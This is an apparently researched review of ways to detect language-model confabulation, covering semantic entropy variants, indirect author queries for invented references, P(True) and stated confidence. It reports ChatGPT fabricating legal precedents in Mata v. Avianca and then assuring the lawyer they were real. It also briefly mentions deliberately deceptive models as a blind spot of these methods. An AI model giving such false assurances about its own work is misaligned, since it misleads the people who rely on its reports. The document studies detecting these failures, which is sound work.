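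Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that no comparison of samples could catch. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because the trained classifier did worse even though it could in principle detect other kinds too. That inference is weaker, since the classifier was a simple logistic regression trained on few examples, and a better one might have detected more errors.

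The ranking of methods doesn't hold everywhere. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 70B Chat on the same five kinds of question, and P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of them, scoring 0.86 to 0.74 on biomedical questions. They clustered answers with DeBERTa rather than GPT-3.5, which may partly explain the different ranking. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

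### Turning claims back into questions

A biography makes many claims, and two biographies may agree on some and differ on others, so clustering whole texts by meaning doesn't work. Regenerating one sentence at a time is also unreliable, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and career in the next. Farquhar and colleagues solve this by working backwards from each claim:

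1. A language model splits the biography into single factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer. The instructions rule out yes-or-no questions and ask the model not to give away the facts in the claim.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
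5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

Suppose a biography gives a chemist's birthplace as Leeds, and one of the questions asks where she was born. If the new answers are Leeds, Hull and York, the original claim and the three answers form clusters of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04. If all three answers are Leeds, the entropy is 0. Including the original claim also exposes questions that the model has misinterpreted, because the new answers to those questions will agree with each other but not with the claim.

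To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and a manual check found 45 of them false. They published the collection as FactualBio. Scoring the claims took 18 new answers each, or 2,700 in all.

Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two simpler approaches: asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True) that estimates the probability from ten yes-or-no replies. It was also better for deciding which claims to discard first. Once the most suspect fifth of claims had been discarded, however, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

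The set contains only 45 false claims, so an AUROC measured on it is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction. The test is therefore better evidence that the procedure works on real biographies than of how well it works. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of error, because the questions sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim. They agreed with GPT-4's list of claims in every case, so splitting the text into claims caused no problems.

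GPT-4 often replied that the information was unavailable, which the open models rarely did. Refusals with the same meaning form one cluster and score 0, just as consistent answers about a well-known fact do. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues give a question the maximum score if more than half of its answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided". For an invented book, though, a refusal is the right answer, so a system for detecting nonexistent entities would do better to count abstentions separately.

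### Where clustering goes wrong

Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two forms in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, a mistake that plain entropy avoided. If ten answers split evenly between the two forms, the semantic entropy would be 0.69, even though all ten are true.

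For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in one cluster, but the rule breaks the assumption of transitivity. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers join its cluster. If a full date comes first, there are two clusters, so the score depends on the order of the samples.

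The judge can also merge answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, where the judge counted "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although they are different in that context. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) states more generally that merging distinct meanings makes the entropy too low and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. A wrong merge can therefore hide a fabrication, and a wrong split can raise a false alarm.

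These clustering errors are fairly uncommon on short factual questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found clustering by a large language model about 94% accurate. Most of the mistakes came from splitting wordy refusals into separate clusters. This is a problem for questions about nonexistent entities, where refusals should be common, because a model that consistently declines to answer could look as uncertain as one that invents a different author each time.

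*Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses a judge whose error rates depend on which two meanings it compares. Even when these rates are known exactly, they change how quickly the best possible estimate of semantic entropy improves as the number of answers grows.

### Errors that the method doesn't cover

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to arbitrary errors. They write that the method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, because it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar and colleagues list three such cases: a model that has learned false facts or bad reasoning,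 one whose training doesn't carry over to a new setting, and one that deceives deliberately.

Better clustering doesn't help in these cases, because the sampled answers agree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a Qwen model answered a mathematical question wrongly in the same way every time. The semantic entropy of its answers was low, but the model's hidden state resembled those associated with uncertainty. Any method that uses only the meanings of the answers will miss that kind of signal.

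### Measuring similarity by degree

Most later refinements address semantic entropy's all-or-nothing clustering, which separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Kernel Language Entropy, by Nikitin and colleagues, uses degrees of similarity instead.

Kernel language entropy puts the similarities between the answers into a square matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues can be treated like cluster shares because none is negative and they add up to 1. Similar answers produce one large eigenvalue. Suppose five of ten answers are "1998" and five are "1 October 1998", and the two forms have a similarity of 0.8. The only eigenvalues above zero are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. Treating the two forms as unrelated would give 0.69, and treating them as identical would give 0. Nikitin and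 colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

They tested the method on 60 combinations of model and question set, and it usually beat semantic entropy. For Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.84 on trivia, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy, and 0.87 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.74. For Falcon 40B, it did slightly worse than semantic entropy on one set, with 0.76 compared with 0.78.

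Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, address a problem with discrete semantic entropy that grows with answer length. When all ten answers fall into separate clusters, the entropy is always 2.30, however similar the answers are. Longer answers produced more clusters, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B.

Their measure, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, skips clustering altogether. For n answers a₁ to aₙ, it is

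SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ sets how strongly the closest ones dominate. An answer with near neighbours lowers the score, and an isolated one raises it. The AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 for four other models. Surprisingly, the similarity they used was word overlap, which semantic entropy was designed to avoid. It probably causes less trouble here because the measure doesn't have to decide whether two answers are identical in meaning.

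*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets each answer belong partly to several groups, so the result no longer depends on the order of the samples. It also replaces ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has a parameter α that controls how much weight the larger groups get. At the preferred setting, α = 2, Rényi entropy is −ln(λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where the λs are the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. Shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give 1.20, compared with 1.28 for ordinary entropy, because the rarer meanings count for less.

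Their comparison covers four models and averages over four question sets, with ten samples for each question. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Model | Number of meanings | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | Average similarity | Li and Du |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.790 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
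| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

Li and Du's measure scored between 0.008 and 0.026 higher than semantic entropy. A much simpler method, the average similarity between pairs of answers, achieved most of that gain and came within about 0.006 of their measure in every row. They chose α = 2 after trying several values on the same question sets, so their lead over the simple average may be smaller on new questions.

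Kernel Language Entropy did less well here than in its original tests, gaining at most 0.016 AUROC and losing slightly on the smallest model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that its black-box version did no better than discrete semantic entropy. Together, the comparisons suggest that graded similarity helps, usually by 0.01 to 0.04 AUROC.

A comparison of similarity measures supports keeping the entailment judge. For Llama 3.2 1B, Li and Du's method scored 0.794 when it relied almost entirely on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), 0.804 when it relied almost entirely on entailment, and 0.809 when it weighted both equally. Embeddings tend to rate answers on the same topic as similar even when the answers contradict each other. Emb-SE, the method in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, drops entailment and adds checks on how compact and well separated the clusters are.

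### Meanings that the samples miss

Ten sampled answers can have at most ten different meanings, so their discrete semantic entropy can't exceed ln 10 = 2.30. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 possible authors, the true entropy is ln 50 = 3.91. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirm that discrete semantic entropy is too low on average at the usual sample sizes.

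They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n answers contain k different meanings, and f of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total is

number of meanings ≈ k × n / (n − f)

For the invented book, this gives 4 × 10 / 9, or about 4.4 authors. Correcting the entropy for the missing share raises it from 1.28 to 1.45. The estimate requires dividing by zero when every answer is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate from the entailment model's probabilities.

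They took the entropy of 100 answers as the true value and measured how far estimates from ten answers were from it. For all five open models they tested, the correction more than halved the mean squared error on biomedical questions. On HotpotQA, a set of general questions, it cut the error by about a third.

A more accurate estimate of entropy doesn't necessarily make a better detector, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, the corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than other estimates of semantic entropy. But two estimates of the number of meanings, used on their own, outranked every other black-box method except one. Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy came sixth out of ten. As in Kuhn and colleagues' first experiments, counting meanings did nearly as well as more elaborate calculations.

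Farquhar and colleagues advise that about five answers are enough, but Li and Du's measure improved with more. With answers from Llama 3.2 1B, its average score across the four question sets rose from 0.729 with three answers to 0.775 with five and 0.809 with ten. Using 50 answers brought no further gain.

### Changing how the answers are drawn

More samples don't help if the model's answers vary too little. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give nearly the same answer each time even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. It proposes further training to encourage varied answers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and searches for alternative answers with different meanings. A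 cruder option is to adjust the temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because higher settings gave more varied but less accurate answers, while Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling made little difference.

Other methods avoid repeated sampling. Semantic entropy probes, for instance, are small classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal states. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use only the token probabilities of a single answer. They combine the average and maximum token entropy and compare the result with a reference distribution. Across eight question sets and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between this method and those that need several samples.

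## Asking for the authors of a reference that may not exist

Agrawal and colleagues checked references produced by language models the way detectives question witnesses, separately and with open questions. Two witnesses asked "Was the suspect holding a gun in their right hand?" can both say yes without having seen a gun, but their answers are unlikely to match by chance if they are asked to "Describe in detail what the suspect was holding". For references, a direct query asks whether a title exists, and an indirect query asks who wrote it. The researchers expected that a model would often say yes to an invented title several times in a row but would rarely name the same authors each time.

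They took the interviewing advice from *The inconsistent suspect* by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag (2013), a review of how consistent liars and truth-tellers are. Later evidence about people is weaker than the analogy suggests. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, four meta-analyses covering 52 studies, found that liars were as consistent from one statement to the next as truth-tellers. The result for consistency between members of a group was inconclusive. Liars stood out clearly only when researchers compared their statements with other evidence.

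However, liars can rehearse, and accomplices can agree on a story. A model's separate sessions share no memory, so its answers can't be coordinated, but they can still contain the same guess because they come from the same training.

### Three answers and three comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues gave a model a title and asked for its authors three times, in separate sessions at temperature 1. They told the model to list only the names, in a fixed format. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model listed Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein in one session, and Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another.

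The same model then read the lists in pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as middle initials and accents. The two lists above scored 0. Three lists make three pairs, and the title's score is the average of their ratings. If two lists match and the third shares no names with them, the score is (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33%. Agrawal and colleagues had first tried ordinary text matching, but it was inaccurate and needed tuning.

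If the model replies that it can't find the work, the overlap is 0, which counts as a sign that the reference is invented. But a cautious model also gets 0 for a real paper if it declines to name the authors.

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues wrote three direct queries. The simplest asks whether the reference exists. Another adds that a language model produced the reference, and the longest also shows other references alongside it. They asked the model each query ten times at temperature 1 and scored the reference by the share of replies containing "yes".

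### The test on 1,000 titles per model

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science and asked each model to list five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. Each model then checked only its own titles.

To label the titles, the researchers searched Bing for each one in quotation marks and counted a title with no results as invented. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the search on all 100, and the other three on 99 each.

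The labels aren't perfect, because Bing's quoted search can return inexact matches. It matched ChatGPT's title "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" to a news headline about an encryption breakthrough, so the title counted as real. The web is also only a stand-in for the training data, which Agrawal and colleagues couldn't see.

The table shows how many titles each model invented and which single query worked best on them.

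| Model | Invented titles | Best single query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Plain direct query, by a hair |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, with a note that a model wrote the title |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, with a note that a model wrote the title |

These rates are now history, as all six models date from 2023 or earlier.

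On GPT-4, the indirect query reached an AUROC of 0.878 and the plain direct query 0.887. With 1,000 titles, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.02, so the two are tied. On ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect query was clearly ahead. It was also the better filter for compiling a reading list, because fewer of the titles it kept were invented when both queries kept the same number.

On GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, no method worked well, and results were worst on the smallest model. A weak model has learned author lists for few real papers, so its answers vary for real and invented titles alike.

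Agrawal and colleagues averaged the three direct scores, then averaged the result with the indirect score, and this combination had the highest AUROC on every model. The two kinds of query seem to fail on different titles. Direct queries tended to lead models to accept titles that merely sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic nobody has surveyed, partly because models are inclined to say yes, while indirect queries tended to lead them to reject real works whose authors they couldn't name.

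The experiment used about 6.6 million tokens on the three OpenAI models and cost $412, including $75 for web searches. For GPT-4, checking a title indirectly took about 580 tokens, twice as many as the plain direct query but fewer than the longest direct query. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and acknowledged that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes such a lookup as the natural design for checking citations in bulk.

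The researchers were more interested in what the result implies about why models fabricate. If a model can often pick out its own invented titles, it already has much of the information it needs to avoid them. They concluded that changing how a model generates text might reduce fabrication, but it was less clear that the model needed different training. This conclusion is weakest for the small models, which could barely tell their invented titles from real ones.

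### Invented titles that resemble real ones

GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When Agrawal and colleagues asked for its authors, all three answers were Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. In both cases, the model was confident about authors who had written a different book.

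Agrawal and colleagues published the indirect scores of 120 randomly chosen titles, 30 real and 30 invented from each of two models. The table shows how many received each score, using the labels from the web search.

| Overlap score | GPT-4, invented | GPT-4, real | ChatGPT, invented | ChatGPT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 2 | 23 | 8 |
| Above 0 but below 50% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 50% to 99% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
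| 100% | 1 | 19 | 1 | 11 |

Both of the invented titles that scored 100% closely resemble real ones. GPT-4's was *Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach*, and the real book is *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM: Perspectives and Method*. Resembling a real title doesn't always lead to false agreement, since many of the invented titles that scored 0 also had a close match. False agreement also has other causes, since GPT-4's *Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism* scored 78% although a manual search found nothing similar.

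If a score below 50% counts as a warning, the method catches 27 of GPT-4's 30 invented titles and wrongly flags 9 of its 30 real ones. For ChatGPT, it catches 29 and wrongly flags 13. These rates are rough, with only 30 titles in each group, but most of the errors are clearly false alarms.

Newer models still often produce near copies of real titles. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references and sorted those that didn't match a database entry by how close they came to one. Over half were so close that they were probably real papers. Of the rest, about three quarters were corrupted versions of real titles, and only about one in seven resembled nothing on record. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were exceptions, producing far more titles only loosely based on real work. Such a title may be less likely to lead a model to name one particular book's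 authors, though Naser didn't test this.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) found a similar blend in a reference from GPT-4.1, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The model credited it to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two famous papers with nearly identical titles but no such review. Niimi suggests that a model merges records that resemble one another. If so, even very famous works cause errors, because the model readily attaches their authors' names to similar titles.

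### Real papers whose authors the model can't name

The opposite error occurs when a model can recall a real title but not who wrote it. ChatGPT scored 0 on the real *Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach*, a title it had produced, and GPT-4 scored 8% on "Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review". Agrawal and colleagues regard this error as less serious because accepting an invented reference usually does more harm than rechecking a real one.

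For obscure papers, the error is probably very common, even in newer models. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 real papers in eight scientific fields. They combined the true names with those in the model's answer and measured what share appeared in only one of the two lists. For papers with at most two citations, the share was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude.

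Zhong and colleagues drew their sample from 1.92 million papers, more than a third of which have two citations or fewer. Their prompt gave no option to decline, so a model in ordinary use might admit ignorance more often. They also checked whether answers were correct, not whether they agreed with each other. But a model that doesn't know a paper's authors is unlikely to give the same list three times, so the indirect query would probably flag most such papers.

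False alarms should be less frequent when a model checks its own references than when a user pastes in an obscure title from elsewhere, because the works that models cite unprompted are mostly famous. In Naser's audit, the real papers that the models cited had median citation counts of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields.

Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice version, with the true authors and three other teams of the same size from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correcting for guessing. It may have matched names to the topic without remembering the paper, but it still did much better than chance when one wrong option included a real collaborator of the first author. The models evidently have more information about authors than they can produce when asked to name them. The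 multiple-choice test doesn't help to check a title on its own, because the true authors must be among the options.

Asking for only the first author might reduce false alarms. When GPT-4o got at least one name right, it missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth 71% of the time. Niimi similarly found that GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors well before co-authors. The models also add extra names to short lists. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them wrong. Two answers can therefore agree on the real author and still overlap little because of the extra names.

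### Asking for the year, the venue or the content

Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year and venue, but warn that the answers can vary for real works too. A computer science paper often appears as a preprint, then at a workshop, then at a conference and then in a journal, under the same title but in different years. A model that has seen all four versions could give four different correct answers.

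Years are also easy to guess. If a model picks one author at random from 50 equally plausible names, at least two of three answers will match about 6% of the time. With five equally plausible years, that rises to 52%. Niimi's results suggest that models often guess the year this way. Among the GPT-4.1 references that were partly right, those to more highly cited papers had more accurate titles, authors and journals, but not more accurate years. Niimi suggests that the model infers a likely period from the topic. If so, it would do the same for an invented title, and its answers would cluster on the same few years.

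*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better recall of years than Niimi does, perhaps partly because Niimi's figures cover only references that already contained an error. A model asked to reconstruct the records of 50 publications usually gave the right year, but its full dates were mostly wrong because it usually answered 1 January. A default like this is a poor basis for an indirect query, since the model can repeat it every time without knowing anything about the publication.

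Asking for the venue also looks like a poor choice, because it would raise false alarms on most real papers. In Niimi's data, journal names, like co-authors, were almost never right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations.

For items other than references, Agrawal and colleagues propose asking for "notable, distinguishing details" and using a model to compare the answers. The details have to be hard to guess from the name alone. Three summaries of an invented survey of network security would probably agree, because most of its content can be guessed from the title.

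Asking for a paper's authors can also catch a reference that pairs a real title with the wrong names. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates this error from inventing a whole paper. If three answers agree with each other but not with the names listed, the title is probably real and the listed names are probably wrong. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this because their models generated only titles.

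### Newer models, court cases and people

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2025 and 2026. Naser's audit comes closest, but it repeated the request for references instead of asking for their authors. Each of the ten models answered the same prompts three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a database entry 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for citations it gave in two or three runs.

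The gap shows that repetition is still informative in newer models, but the figures depend on how strictly Naser defines a match. By the strict standard, GPT-5-mini invented the smallest share of its citations (11.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest (56.8%). Naser checked 75 near matches and found that 71 were real. Counting near matches as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%, so many of the citations that appeared only once were probably real too.

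Court cases are a harder test, because some questions about them have few possible answers. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, questioned four models from 2023 about thousands of US federal cases. When asked directly whether a case was real, GPT-3.5 confirmed 66% of invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of invented district court cases. GPT-4 confirmed at most 7%, but Dahl and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to deny that any case exists, real or not.

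They also asked who wrote the majority opinion, which is like asking for a paper's authors. Only a limited number of justices have sat on the Supreme Court, and the models named a few of them far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean. A model that overuses one justice's name can give it in every sample, even with no information about the case.

Dahl and colleagues measured how misleading such agreement could be. They drew ten answers at temperature 1, took the share that matched the temperature-0 answer as the model's confidence, and compared it with how often the temperature-0 answer was right. Confidence was too high for every model. The average gap, over all questions with a known answer, was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2.

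Questions about content had the opposite problem. Dahl and colleagues asked twice for a case's central holding, meaning the legal principle it established, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. The two answers did so at least 63% of the time even though every case was real, so a check based on holdings would have flagged most of the cases as suspect.

These models are old, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that fabrications were still appearing in filings by prominent law firms in April 2026.

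For people, a good indirect question asks for something specific that few pages mention. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. GPT-4o's output was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002, which is a year late. The title is plausible for a machine learning researcher, and a direct question about whether that dissertation exists would have given GPT-4o the title that needed checking.

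## Asking the model whether its own claim is true

When an answer looks doubtful, most people ask the model directly whether it is true, which indirect queries avoid. Asking directly takes one extra prompt and doesn't require comparing samples. The model can reply with yes or no, or write out a confidence score. Researchers can also ignore the reply and read a probability from the model's output.

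### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, called that probability P(True). The model first answers a question as usual. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer" and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The researchers then look at the probabilities that the model gives to the two options as its next token. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the variant spellings of each word and divides:

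P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If "True" has a probability of 42% and "False" 18%, P(True) is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70. When token probabilities are hidden, the share of "True" replies can be used instead, as in Farquhar and colleagues' ten-reply version.

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. When the largest model judged answer options from existing multiple-choice tests, its probabilities matched its accuracy well. It was worse at judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. One likely reason is that a model's own answers are ones it already rated as probable, so it tends to rate its mistakes as plausible too. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the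 answers came from a smaller model.

P(True) worked better when the prompt also listed other answers that the model had sampled at temperature 1. In one example, the question asks for the third president of the United States and the proposed answer is James Monroe. Above it, the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. Monroe is a plausible guess because he was an early president, but the list shows the model other candidates and includes the correct one twice. This is the same evidence that resampling methods use, but here the model does the comparison itself. A list of five different authors for an invented book should likewise look suspicious, but one invented name repeated five times would probably make the check worse. The list helped most with short answers and less with programs and worked solutions.

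In another experiment, the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Models may make a similar mistake when asked about nonexistent entities, such as who wrote an invented book, because no name is right.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know", and used the share of correct answers among 30 samples as the training target. Such a score could flag an unfamiliar title before the model invents details about it. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, so it may not generalize to unfamiliar kinds of questions.

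### Confidence as a written number

Commercial chatbots often don't show token probabilities, so many studies ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) did this for questions about tables. The AUROC column shows how well the stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers | Mean stated confidence | AUROC |
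|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.812 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both overconfident by about 23 percentage points, but only Gemini's confidence scores were useful, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same score every time. Overconfidence alone does little harm to a detector, since a user can set the cut-off at 95 instead of 50. For GPT-4o-mini, comparing its answers across several formats raised the AUROC to 0.735, so agreement between answers was again more informative than a direct question.

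Newer models also differ in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models that search for their answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

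A model writes a confidence score the same way it writes any other text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the score may reflect learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty. The problem is clearest in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

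Kim and colleagues found one case in which stated confidence is reliable. When a model declines to answer, its score is almost always near zero. They conclude that the score adds little, because the user already knows this from the refusal.

### An invented court case

In 2023 a lawyer for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. The sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), from the federal court for the Southern District of New York, lists the lawyer's prompts, including "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT made the cases up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with the names of three real judges, and with a citation and a docket number that belong to two other cases.

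The lawyer asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He also asked, "Are the other cases you provided fake", and ChatGPT said they were real too.

He gave conflicting accounts of when this happened. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before relying on the cases in court. He later said he asked only after the cases had been filed and the court had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and that the reply confirmed his suspicions. The court treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on him, a colleague and their firm. ChatGPT clearly confirmed its own fabrication, but it is unclear whether the confirmation misled anyone.

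The text of the invented decision was better evidence that it was fabricated than ChatGPT's answer about it. The decision opens with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but then turns to Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking.

The phrase "you provided" suggests that the invented cases were still in the conversation when he asked. Starting a new conversation might not have helped, because when Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about invented cases with no earlier conversation, it also confirmed most of them.

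### Errors that snowball

Training teaches a model to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, so after several paragraphs about a court case, a sentence confirming that the case exists fits better than a retraction. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this effect as a false premise or repeated wrong answer strengthening the learned association with the fabricated answer.

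Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested how much the earlier text matters. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them. The sets cover whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with Yes or No and then justified it. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

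The researchers then took the false claim from each wrong justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 had denied that 9677 is prime and factored it as 13 × 745, but when asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these false claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model committed to a wrong answer and then produced a falsehood to support it.

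The averages include tasks that differ in whether the model has to rely on memory. The prompts for the flight questions contain everything the model needs, and both models recognised about 95% of their invented flights. The senator questions depend on memory, and GPT-4 missed about a quarter of its false claims on them. For example, it said that Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, graduated from Dartmouth College, which he never attended. In a new session, it confirmed this claim and added that he had graduated in 1917.

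Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly changed the error rates.

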